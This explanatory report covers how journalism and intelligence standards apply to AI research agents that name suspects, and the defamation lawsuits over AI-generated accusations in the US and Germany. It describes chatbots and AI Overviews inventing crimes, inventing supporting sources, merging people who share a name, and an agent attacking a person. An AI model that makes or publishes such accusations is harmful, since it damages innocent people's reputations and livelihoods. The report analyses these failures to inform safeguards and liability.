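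In Britain, the BBC's *Section 8* requires journalists to consider, early in an investigation, whether they can justify naming a suspect before charges. The law is also stricter than in the United States. Oxford University Press' *McNae's 26e Chapter 5 additional material*, a supplement to a media law textbook, explains that suspects can normally expect the fact that they are under investigation to remain private. In 2014, the BBC reported that police were searching a flat belonging to the singer Cliff Richard, who was never charged. The report was correct and the police had supplied the information, but in 2018 a judge awarded Richard £210,000 in initial damages for invading his privacy.

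British broadcasters must also give people a chance to answer serious allegations. The BBC's *Guidance* (2025) on this right of reply says that replies can improve accuracy as well as fairness. Reporters can invite the person to an interview, ask for a written statement or telephone. The gun dealer whom people mistook for an ICE agent could have told any caller that he had never been to Minnesota. A reply won't always settle the matter, since guilty people also deny allegations and an innocent person may have no alibi. It helps only if the reporter is willing to hold the story while checking the answer.

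### Stating likelihood and confidence separately

Intelligence analysts often have to give a judgement before the evidence is complete. In the United States, they follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that ties each expression of likelihood to a range of probabilities, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). The last column below shows what the upper part of the scale would mean if an agent with accurate probabilities used it to name people.

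| Expression | Probability | Wrong names in every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 45–55 |
| Likely | 55–80% | 20–45 |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 5–20 |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 1–5 |

An agent that published every name it considered "very likely" to be correct could accuse one innocent person for every four guilty ones.

Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. Take the hit-and-run in which a passenger called the driver Martin and the car had a hospital parking permit. An agent might report that a particular Martin is very likely the driver, then add in a separate sentence that its confidence is low because it has not checked how many hospital staff drive that model of car. Unlike a score of 90%, this would tell the reader what to check next. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same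 sentence, so that readers don't mistake one for the other.

The separation has not worked as well as its designers hoped. A critique written in 2019 and released by the National Intelligence University (2024) found that analysts and their readers were still confused about what confidence levels meant. Agencies defined them differently, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The two measures also overlap, since poor sources should reduce both. The critique calls it "nonsensical" to say that something will almost certainly happen and then express low confidence in that judgement. Its options include defining confidence levels more clearly and dropping them.

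An agent could avoid much of this confusion by giving its reasons in plain words. For example, readers learn more from "Nobody has checked where he was that night" than from "moderate confidence".

ODNI's directive also requires analysts to separate information from assumptions, consider other explanations and say what new evidence would change their minds. Its rule against avoiding difficult judgements just "to minimize the risk of being wrong" would suit research agents badly. The rule makes sense when a government has to prepare for a possible attack, but an agent that declines to guess who is behind an anonymous account usually does very little harm.

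### Richard Jewell and the Atlanta bombing

On 27 July 1996, Richard Jewell, a security guard at the Atlanta Olympics, noticed an abandoned backpack in a crowded park. He alerted police and helped move people away before a bomb inside it exploded, killing one woman and injuring more than 100 people. Three days later an Atlanta newspaper reported that the FBI suspected Jewell of planting the bomb, and news organisations around the world repeated the story.

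The FBI had some reason to check Jewell. At the 1984 Olympics in Los Angeles, a police officer had planted a bomb and then pretended to discover it. Jewell was a former sheriff's deputy who wanted to return to police work, and investigators thought he fitted the profile of a man who stages a crisis to become a hero. But the profile would also fit many other security guards, and hardly any of them plant bombs, so it was very weak evidence that he was guilty.

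There was also good evidence in Jewell's favour. Someone had called in a warning from a pay phone several blocks from the park at about the time Jewell was dealing with the backpack, and he could not have been in both places. An accomplice could have made the call, but investigators had no evidence of one. FBI agents still pursued him, and persuaded him to answer questions by telling him they were making a training film.

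Prosecutors never charged Jewell, and in October 1996 they wrote to him that he was not a target of the investigation. Eric Rudolph, who had no connection to Jewell, pleaded guilty to the bombing in 2005.

The original newspaper report was right that the FBI suspected Jewell. Other newsrooms could confirm that with the FBI, but their calls added no evidence that he had planted the bomb. Checking whether a source made an accusation is easier than checking whether the accusation is true, and a research agent that cites its sources can also mistake the first check for the second. Waiting for charges would have kept Jewell's name out of the news, but it would not have protected Richardson or Lipps, whom prosecutors charged.

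### Do these standards prevent wrong accusations?

No well-known study compares how often investigators name the wrong person with and without standards like these. Neither the Berkeley Protocol nor ODNI's directive gives an error rate. ODNI has a scale for rating reports against its standards, but van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, asks whether that scale is reliable or valid. A report could get a perfect rating and still name the wrong person, because the rating would show only that the analyst had followed the standards.

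The cases don't fill this gap. They include a published success, the identification of Krasikov, and a famous failure, that of Jewell. Professionals working from much the same tip disagreed about Stepanov, and the intelligence agency that found the tip credible presumably had its own standards. Police "lead only" rules show that a written standard can fail when officers find a way to comply without really checking.

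Researchers could fairly test the Protocol by giving two groups of investigators the same traces and having only one group follow it. Some cases should leave out the right person, so researchers can also see how often each group declines to name anyone. Research agents could take the same test, and running thousands of cases would be cheaper with them than with human investigators.

For now, the strongest argument for these standards is that some of the rules would have exposed specific mistakes. Tracing the tweet about the Boston police scanner to its source would have shown that police had never mentioned Tripathi. Looking for evidence in Lipps's favour would have led to her bank records. These cases are a reasonable basis for adopting the rules, but they don't show how many errors the rules would prevent or how many correct identifications they would delay.

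### Which steps an agent can do

The Berkeley Protocol, which predates today's research agents, says investigators must understand the automated tools they use, and either they or the developers must be able to explain those tools in court. This is difficult with a language model because its developer can describe how it was trained but usually can't say exactly why it chose one candidate over another. A log of the agent's searches and the pages it opened would at least let someone else repeat the work.

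The BBC's new editorial guidelines, published in June 2025 and in effect from that September, address AI directly, according to *Changes to the Editorial Guidelines following consultation* (2025). The BBC's *Section 3* makes a senior editorial figure responsible for overseeing the introduction and continuing use of any AI. That person should seek advice from the BBC's editorial policy team before deciding to introduce it. The senior figure may never see a particular name the AI produces, so an editor would still need to consider each suspect separately.

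An agent can do much of the work that these professions require, but some steps only make sense if a person can answer for them:

| Step | What an agent can do | What needs an accountable person |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | List assumptions and rival explanations, and log its searches | Decide whether the search is lawful and justified |
| Collection and preservation | Save pages and compute hashes | Control access to the evidence and testify about how it was handled |
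| Verification | Find the earliest copy, compare dates and places, and look for an alibi | Win a witness's trust, protect confidential sources and engage a forensic expert |
| Analysis | Argue against its own candidate and estimate the likelihood | Decide whether the evidence is strong enough for the purpose |
| Right of reply | Draft questions | Put them to the right person and hold the story if the answer raises doubts |
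| Publication | Draft a report and check later whether the case has changed | Approve the name, correct errors and accept the consequences |

The work in the agent's half of the table is still valuable. Few reporters have time to test twenty rival explanations or check an old case every month, and an agent could easily do both.

An agent can email someone to ask for a reply to an allegation, but if it has confused two people with the same name, it may write to the wrong one, and the email would itself accuse a stranger of a crime. A reporter who telephones can first check who has answered and, if something doesn't fit, end the call before making the allegation.

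## American defamation suits over invented accusations

An email that accuses a stranger of a crime can also lead to a lawsuit. American courts have begun to apply defamation law, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation, to text written by AI. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review in yam News of five disputes, four of them American, found no award of damages against an AI company as of 15 November 2026. But in February 2026, a federal jury ordered a woman to pay $10 million after she used tarot cards to accuse someone of murder.

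### What a plaintiff has to prove

The details vary by state, but a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them, communicated it to someone else and was at fault. Usually the plaintiff must also prove harm.

"He embezzled from a charity" is a statement of fact. The claim that Scott Shambaugh was insecure would probably count as opinion. A statement can be about a person without naming them. For example, a judge let the two men pictured under the "Bag Men" headline sue the *New York Post*. The false tip about the Philadelphia murder didn't describe anyone, so probably nobody had a claim.

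Publication only requires that one person other than the subject of the statement receives it. A chatbot's answer to a single user is enough, and so is a research agent's private report to an employer. An accusation in a draft that nobody has read has not been published.

The level of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. Private people usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. Public figures have to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Meghan Adams (2026) explains that a public figure needs clear and convincing evidence of actual malice at trial. If the defendant is a company, the evidence must concern the state of mind of the people responsible for the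 publication.

Most of the innocent people in the Boston, Minneapolis and face recognition cases were private individuals. The Supreme Court ruled in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* in 1979 that an accuser can't turn someone into a public figure just by making them notorious.

Some accusations, called defamatory per se, are so damaging that a plaintiff doesn't have to prove a specific loss. In Idaho they include accusations of a crime or serious sexual misconduct, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024). Tennessee doesn't recognise this category, but its courts accept evidence of humiliation or emotional distress in place of financial loss.

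### Why Mark Walters lost

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to AEI, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period when the case was filed. After more questions, it produced a summary anyway, writing that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation as its chief financial officer. Walters had never held that job, and the complaint made no such accusation.

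Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, was suspicious. He established within about an hour and a half that the claims were false, and he never published them, ABA Journal reported.

Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court. Judge Tracie Cason let the case go forward in January 2024 without giving detailed reasons, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. After both sides had gathered evidence, OpenAI asked her to decide the case without a trial, and she ruled in its favour on 19 May 2025. She gave three grounds, each sufficient by itself, in an order quoted at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog.

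The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as stating "actual facts". ChatGPT had told him it couldn't read the complaint, he had seen repeated disclaimers, and he knew from experience that it sometimes made things up. He also hadn't believed the accusation.

Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would make the company liable for every mistake, "no matter the care it took". Walters needed to show what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, but he offered no evidence of this. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to prevent such errors were "industry-leading", and Walters presented no expert to dispute this. Cason also found that Walters was a public figure and had not proved actual malice.

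His claim for damages failed because he admitted he had suffered no harm. The court couldn't presume harm because the case involved a matter of public concern and he hadn't shown actual malice. He also couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. yam News found no report of an appeal.

### Would the same defences protect a published report?

OpenAI argued that the outcome "would be the same if it involved a newspaper, book, or blog", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. That is plausible if the newspaper's only reader distrusts it, checks the story and tells nobody. But when an agent publishes its report, the accusation reaches people who know much less than Riehl did.

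Suppose the agent that checked the hospital's accounts posts an article saying that the finance director stole $200,000, with links to the invoices. A reader who finds the article through a search may not know that an AI wrote it, and will not have seen the warnings that the agent's operator saw. The reader also can't tell from the article that the agent never opened the board's minutes. The "actual facts" defence would therefore be much weaker than in Walters's case. If the hospital suspends the director, the defence that nobody suffered harm would also be much weaker.

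Tedone (2026) argues in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that as people come to trust AI systems and use them for everyday decisions, courts may find it harder to assume that a reasonable user disbelieves a chatbot.

Fault would be harder for the director to prove, but he could prepare a better case than Walters did. Cason asked what care a publisher would take with the "skill and experience normally exercised by members of its profession". It's unclear which profession a research agent's developer belongs to. If courts compare AI companies only with one another, Goldman notes, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets its own standard. If they compare an agent's report with a journalist's or an investigator's, the director could point out that nobody asked him to respond to the accusation.

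He could also cite measured error rates. Wen and Li found that when agents named actors with high confidence, they were right only 48% of the time. An operator who knew this and let an agent publish such names automatically would struggle to call that reasonable care. His complaint would concern a particular use with a known error rate, which is much more specific than Walters's objection that ChatGPT sometimes hallucinates.

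Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) reports that a clinic at New York University's law school suggested another test in a brief to Cason's court. The clinic wanted the judge to ask whether OpenAI could have prevented the error by using a different design. For an agent with access to a website, an obvious alternative design is to hold any accusation against a named person until somebody approves it.

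The actual malice defence would probably hold up best, because if nobody reads an article before the agent posts it, nobody knows that it is false. A politician could argue that letting an agent publish unread accusations is itself reckless. Cason's reasoning counts against this, since she held that knowing a system can make mistakes isn't even negligence. But hers is a trial court's decision, and judges in other states don't have to follow it.

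### Robby Starbuck's warnings to Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware for $15 million in October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him between 14 August and 17 October that year. They include accusations of rape, a conviction for assault, a shooting and the abuse of an ex-wife who doesn't exist. He says the tools invented sources to support such claims. Google has not argued that any of the statements are true.

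Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, whereas Starbuck says he had warned Google repeatedly. He complained on X in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements dates from two days after the second letter.

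A Google spokesman said the claims mostly concerned Bard hallucinations that the company had "addressed in 2023". That doesn't fit the complaint well, since all 22 statements date from 2025. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also describes the case as one about Bard's output. Adams treats the earlier Bard episode only as possible evidence of what Google knew.

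On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether he could possibly win, which is an easy test to meet. Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or harm. It relied on Walters's case, but Cason had decided that case after seeing the evidence, and Adams had no evidence of which disclaimers, if any, users saw. She also noted that Delaware doesn't require a reader to have believed the accusation.

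The letters may be Starbuck's best evidence, but Adams had not seen them. If they identified these accusations, reached the people responsible for the tools and led to no correction, they could support a finding that Google knowingly kept publishing falsehoods. If they covered only other statements, they would show that Google knew its tools made mistakes about Starbuck, but not that it knew about these ones.

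Other parts of his case look much weaker. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Adams accepted both as possible because neither side had yet produced evidence about what the system can do. The AI's statements are nearly worthless as evidence, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to other people's conversations or its developers' motives. It could have made up the number of users, as it can make up an ex-wife. Google's records would be far better evidence.

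Those records may determine whether there was any publication. If only Starbuck received the 22 statements, he would lose on that point. He says his children and colleagues received them, and that two people approached him in 2025 about things Google's AI had told them. His lawyer acknowledged that they might have to identify the two later.

Starbuck had already sued Meta over a chatbot's claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They settled in August 2025 for an undisclosed amount, and he agreed to advise the company on political bias and hallucinations. The settlement left the legal questions open.

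### Wolf River Electric's cancelled contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar installation company in Minnesota, may have a stronger case because it says it can show what a false accusation cost it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. No government had ever sued the company, but former customers said they had searched for it on Google and read that Minnesota's attorney general had taken it to court over deceptive sales practices.

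The company sued in March 2025 over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. It alleges that the summaries cited numerous sources, none of which contained the accusation. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive told them the story was false. A working link can make an invented claim more convincing even when the linked page doesn't support it. An agent could catch such errors by opening each page it cites and looking for the claim. A plaintiff might argue that reasonable care requires this check.

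The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls Wolf River's case against Google considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of financial losses. If a court agrees that it is not a public figure, Wolf River would generally need to prove only negligence to recover those losses.

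The amount of damage is much less certain. A letter served with the complaint put it at $24.7 million for 2024, and a court filing three months later estimated between $110 million and $210 million. To justify figures like these, Wolf River will have to show how many customers left because of the AI summaries.

Google tried to move the case to federal court, but on 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. He did not consider whether the summaries were defamatory, and yam News found no later ruling on that question by mid-November.

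### Section 230 and text that nobody else wrote

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. It bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". So Mustapha Kharbouch, the Brown student falsely accused on X, could try to sue the people who wrote the posts, but would have great difficulty suing X for hosting them.

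An AI company could argue that its model only rearranges what other people have written, much as a search engine shows excerpts from web pages, and that nothing appears until a user asks for it. But Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and a language model composes its own sentences. A few days after the Starbuck ruling, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh discussed the issue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), which takes the position that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

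That position seems right for Walters and Wolf River, if their accounts are accurate, because no other person had supplied the accusation. It is harder to apply when a chatbot repeats someone else's claim. When Grok wrongly named Michael Mallinson as Charlie Kirk's killer, the name came from a fake news account on X. If a chatbot quoted that account word for word, its developer would have a fairly good argument that someone else provided the information. The argument would be weaker if the chatbot asserted in its own words that Mallinson was the killer, and it would not cover a claim, added by the chatbot, that police had confirmed the name.

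When an agent conflates Daniel Reyes the applicant with Daniel Reyes the fraudster, every page it cites about either man may be accurate. The false statement exists only because the agent combined the pages, so it would also be difficult to say that the people who wrote them provided it.

Neither Cason's order nor Google's arguments to Adams depended on Section 230, so those rulings leave the question open. ASIS International (2026) reported that a Munich court, applying German law, found that AI Overviews were more than a list of links.

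Section 230 also covers users. If courts decide that an AI company is the provider of what its model writes, the company could be liable, but someone who reposts the AI's accusation unchanged could argue that Section 230 protects them because the information came from "another" provider. The argument would be weaker for a user who pressed the agent to name a culprit or added claims to its answer.

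### The professor and the tarot cards

A person who writes an accusation gets no such protection. In November 2022, somebody stabbed four University of Idaho students to death. Ashley Guillard, a TikTok user in Texas, cited tarot readings to accuse Rebecca Scofield, a history professor at the university, of ordering the murders to hide an affair with one of the victims. Guillard estimated that she had posted more than 100 videos about it.

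Scofield had never met any of the students and was in Portland, Oregon, when they died. Her lawyers sent Guillard letters demanding that she stop. Guillard kept posting even after the local police announced in late December that they did not believe Scofield was involved, and after Bryan Kohberger, who later pleaded guilty, was arrested that month.

In June 2024 the federal court in Idaho ruled that the videos were defamatory, without a trial on that question. Guillard argued that Scofield had to prove the accusations false. Idaho law was unclear about who had the burden of proof, but the court decided that it made no difference because Scofield had given sworn evidence, supported by the university's records and the police statement, and Guillard had only the tarot readings. The court added that, at the very least, Guillard should have known her claims were false once police had charged someone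 else and there was no evidence linking that person to Scofield.

A jury then decided how much she owed. Scofield testified that the accusations had caused severe anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and nerve pain, according to East Idaho News' *Tarot TikToker must pay $10M to professor she accused in Moscow murders*. In February 2026 the jury awarded Scofield $10 million, of which $6.5 million was for the murder accusations and $3.5 million for the claims about an affair, KIVI-TV reported. WFMD reported that $2.5 million of the total was compensatory and $7.5 million punitive. Scofield's lawyers had asked for $1 million in compensation, according to Idaho Education News' *U of I professor receives $10 million award in defamation case*.

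Guillard, who represented herself at trial, appealed in April (KIVI-TV's *Psychic TikTok influencer appeals $10M verdict in University of Idaho defamation case*, 2026), so the award may still change.

If Guillard had relied on a well-written report with links from a research agent instead of tarot cards, she would have had a better argument that her first video was an honest and reasonable mistake. The report would have done little to excuse another video after police had cleared Scofield.

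### Warnings, complaints and corrections

A disclaimer that helps the company that wrote it can also be used against a user who ignores it. Cason counted ChatGPT's warnings in OpenAI's favour because Riehl had seen them and checked the answer. If Riehl had published the accusation without checking it, Walters could have used the same warnings to show that Riehl had been careless.

A general warning also helps a company most when the plaintiff doesn't know what its staff knew. Starbuck alleges that Google knew about the falsehoods and deliberately biased its AI against him, and Adams noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood. In *Keene v. Google*, an Illinois case over mistaken identity, Google argued that ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as fact because of its disclaimers (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). The judge still let part of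 the case proceed in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

A plaintiff's complaint to the company may be a condition for punitive damages, as it was in Georgia, and the company can't later claim it lacked the information in the complaint. A useful complaint would quote the false statement, give the date and the question that produced it, and attach evidence that the statement is false.

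Correcting an AI system is harder than deleting a web page, because the system may later repeat the same accusation in new words. After Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery, OpenAI changed how newer versions of ChatGPT described him. Older versions returned an error message when users asked about him. Blocking a name stops the accusation but also blocks true answers, possibly including those about other people with the same name.

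OpenAI now accepts requests to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers, including from people without an account. It reviews each request and may refuse. An approved request doesn't change other websites or reports that people have already saved. The process also doesn't help someone like Daniel Reyes, who may never learn what an employer's agent wrote about him.

### Who could be liable

Several companies and people may contribute to one false accusation. The developer trains the model, and the deploying company builds it into a product. The operator sets up a particular agent and chooses its tools, while the user asks the question or passes on the answer. One company can have more than one role, as Google does with AI Overviews. A plaintiff can sue several defendants over the same statement.

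| | What a plaintiff could point to | Likely defence | What the rulings above leave undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | It ignored a specific complaint or a cheap way to prevent the error | It warned users and worked to reduce mistakes | How much care is reasonable, and whether Section 230 applies |
| Deploying company | It showed the accusation to the public with citations that didn't support it | Readers saw a disclaimer | Whether ordinary readers take such answers as fact |
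| Operator | They let the agent publish or send accusations that nobody had read | They didn't know what it would write | Whether the operator counts as the publisher, and whose knowledge matters |
| User | They repeated the accusation without checking it | They reasonably relied on the report | When relying on an agent is reasonable, and whether Section 230 covers reposting |

The user who writes and posts an accusation faces the clearest legal risk, because ordinary defamation law already covers that conduct. Developers have the best record in court, but that record consists mainly of Walters's unusually weak case. Wolf River's suit will better test the liability of a company that both develops and deploys its AI, if the case reaches a ruling on fault.

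The operator's liability is the least settled. Employers are often liable for what employees write as part of their jobs, but an agent isn't an employee. A court could treat the agent as a tool and the operator as the publisher of whatever it posted, much as someone who schedules a newsletter is responsible for sending it. The operator could reply that, unlike someone scheduling a newsletter, they didn't know what the agent would post. This defense may not help much against a private plaintiff, since failing to read an accusation before publication looks careless, but it could defeat a claim by a public figure, who has to prove what someone knew.

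A plaintiff also needs a defendant who can pay. Shambaugh would first have to identify the anonymous operator of the agent that attacked him, and that operator might have little money. In July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a new kind of company that would be a legal person and that AI could run autonomously. Someone defamed by such a company could sue it, but could collect no more than the company owned unless the court also held the people behind it liable.

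## Lawsuits by people confused with someone else

ChatGPT made up the embezzlement it attributed to Mark Walters, but in other disputes an AI summary attributed a real crime to the wrong person. James Keene, an author who once worked with the FBI, is suing Google because its AI Overviews allegedly described him as a murderer serving life in prison. In Germany, a doctor found that Google's answer about him included another professor's criminal conviction. German courts have ordered Google to stop in two such cases, but the orders bring the victims no money.

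### How two people become one

The doctor had been a professor and chief physician at a university hospital until June 2026, according to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. That August, a colleague pointed out an answer that Google's AI Mode had written in response to a search for his name and *Freistellung*, a German word for being released from one's duties. The answer attributed to him a suspension, a conviction and several employment lawsuits that all involved another former university professor.

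The search terms may have contributed to the mistake. If nobody had ever suspended the doctor, few pages about him would contain that word, so a search for both terms would tend to find pages about someone else in a similar job. The language model then had to answer a question about the doctor using material about the other man. Even if each fact was accurate, the answer would be false once the model left out whose conviction it was.

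False accusations are more likely when people share a name. In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after Google's AI summary wrongly described him as a sex offender. The summary had confused him with another man with the same surname. The First Nation later apologised. Credit agencies that matched people by name alone made the same kind of error.

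Two people can also get mixed up because they appear on the same page. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), mentions a graphic designer at the *Sydney Morning Herald* who illustrated an article about a historical child murder. An illustrator's credit puts an innocent person's name next to a description of a crime, and a summary that ignores the page's layout can wrongly accuse that person of it.

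Checking each cited page for the claim could have caught the error about Wolf River, but it would not have cleared the doctor, because a page about the other professor would report a conviction. An agent would also have to compare details such as employer, age and town.

### James Keene and the life sentence

Keene was in prison for a drug offence in the 1990s when the FBI recruited him to befriend Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer serving life for kidnapping. The television series *Black Bird* dramatised the story. Almost any article about Keene mentions Hall and his sentence, which is the most likely reason for Google's mistake.

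Bot Mutiny summarises Keene's allegations. In late May 2025, Google's AI Overviews allegedly stated that he was serving life without parole, citing Wikipedia. They then allegedly added that the sentence was for murdering three women. Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. When someone asked about his net worth, Google allegedly answered that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth".

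Keene says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May and again after 27 June. He says Google privately apologised and blamed an unknown error by its AI. He sued in an Illinois state court, and the case moved to federal court that September.

In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to proceed. Google's disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes" did not end the case, because the two sides disagreed about whether it had appeared. Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene must prove actual malice.

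Keene's amended complaint of 14 October tries to show this by listing errors that appeared long after his warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What an AI Overview allegedly stated | Keene's position |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June | He was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina | False, and he had reported the life sentence claim a year earlier |
| 8 July | He was a "successful drug/gun dealer" | He never sold guns |
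| 27 September | He was a "former drug-dealing kingpin" | He was never a kingpin |
| 28 September | He got ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy | Nobody ever charged him with a weapons offence |

The June statement is by far his best evidence, because it repeats an error he says Google had already apologised for. Google could still argue that whoever apologised had no control over the Overviews, but it would then have to explain why the complaint never reached the people who did.

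The other three are weaker. They exaggerate Keene's real criminal record, and American courts generally reject a defamation claim if the gist of the statement is true. The weapons claims go well beyond his record, but his warnings in 2025 were about a life sentence for murder, so they don't show that Google knew he had never sold guns.

Keene claims at least $2.5 million on the first page of the complaint but later asks for "$250.000.000", which could mean $250 million. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

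### Jeffery Battle and the Microsoft account

In July 2023 Jeffery Battle, an Air Force veteran in Maryland, sued Microsoft over a summary in its Bing search engine. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* explains that the summary combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, a member of the "Portland Seven", who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their first names differ only in the order of two letters.

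According to the complaint, quoted by the law firm BCLP, the summary reported a prison sentence for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. It linked to a Wikipedia page about Jeffrey Leon Battle. A reader who followed the link would have found the prison sentence confirmed, and could have noticed the mistake only by comparing the spelling of the names or the two men's lives.

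No judge decided whether the summary defamed Battle. According to the US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), he had opened a Microsoft account in 2003. Microsoft's terms required American users to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. This requirement covered any claim about its services, including Bing, "under any legal theory" except some intellectual property disputes.

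Microsoft's records showed that Battle had clicked to accept the latest terms in October 2023, three months after he sued. This probably made little difference, because the previous version had the same arbitration clause. On 23 October 2024 the court sent his claims to arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold. Arbitration is usually private, and BCLP says "we may never know" how the dispute ended.

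Bing would have produced the same summary about Battle if he had never opened a Microsoft account, but he might then have kept his right to a public hearing. Many people have accounts with the large companies that develop AI, so similar account terms could keep other cases of mistaken identity out of court.

Battle had asked for money and for the permanent removal of the false information. Microsoft's terms allow an arbitrator to award a person the same damages as a court and to order Microsoft to do something for that person, but not to order changes that would affect anyone else. An arbitrator could therefore tell Microsoft to correct what Bing says about Battle, but not to change how Bing distinguishes people who share a name.

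### The Munich and Aachen rulings

Forrester (2026) reports in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. The clearer example is the Munich I Regional Court's ruling against Google on 28 May 2026, in a case brought by two related publishing companies.

According to the court's judgment, LG München I (2026), when someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). The AI Overview then began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices, including subscription traps and invoices for services supposedly agreed in phone calls that never took place. Its first source was a law firm's warning about another business. The warning didn't mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected the publishers to that business.

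German law treats an ordinary search engine leniently. It is generally liable for what other people's pages contain only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule should also protect its Overviews, but the court disagreed for several reasons:

- **The text was new.** Google's AI had organised the answer in its own way, written its own sentences and made claims that none of the linked pages contained.
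- **Google could check it.** A search engine can't investigate every page on the web, but Google could compare an Overview with the pages it was based on.
- **Search works without it.** Courts had protected search engines because people can't find their way around the internet without them. Ordinary links already meet that need.
- **The publishers had nobody else to sue.** The owners of the linked pages had never made the accusation.

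The last reason matters for conflation in general. If a summary combines true statements from two websites into a false one, neither website has done anything wrong. A rule that also protected the company behind the summary could leave the victim without a remedy.

Google also argued that sensible users know they must check AI answers against the links. The court replied that a false statement doesn't become lawful because readers could disprove it, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The American judge in Walters's case had given more weight to warnings, but she was considering one sceptical user who had seen them. The Munich court found that nothing in the Overview indicated it might be unreliable.

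Google cited bad reviews of the publishers to show that the accusations had some basis. But the reviewers complained about service and deliveries, and none described being tricked into a subscription. The court also held that Google had to show that seriously damaging factual claims were true, whereas in the United States the plaintiff usually has to prove that such claims are false.

The publishers did not win on every point. The court let stand the statement that they worked with a debt collection company, because it wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof and the publishers had not proved it false.

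By the time of the ruling, the original text no longer appeared, and a newer Overview warned readers not to confuse the publishers with the dubious business. The court still banned the false statements, because Google couldn't rule out that its system would repeat them and had not signed a binding promise to prevent this. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. The ruling came in urgent proceedings and is not final. Google said it would appeal, according to UTS.

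The doctor's case went to the Regional Court in Aachen. He had written to Google the day he learned of the answer, but Google refused to act. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also failed, and searches with other terms brought up similar text. By 8 October, when *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (2026) appeared, the court had issued an interim injunction, a provisional order forbidding the false claims.

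Pfitzer reports that the court held Google responsible as a *Störer*, the German term for someone who causes or contributes to a violation of another person's rights. The doctor had told Google about the error, so the older rule for search engines could have led to the same result if the mistake was obvious. The Munich ruling is therefore the better guide to cases where a company writes the accusation itself.

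SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) compares the Munich ruling with a Berlin ruling from four days later, in which a perfume company objected to AI Overviews that recommended cheaper imitations. The Berlin court did not regard the overviews as Google's own use of the trademarks, partly because the text stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one. The two cases involved different law, but the comparison suggests that a company faces less legal risk when its AI summaries add nothing to their sources.

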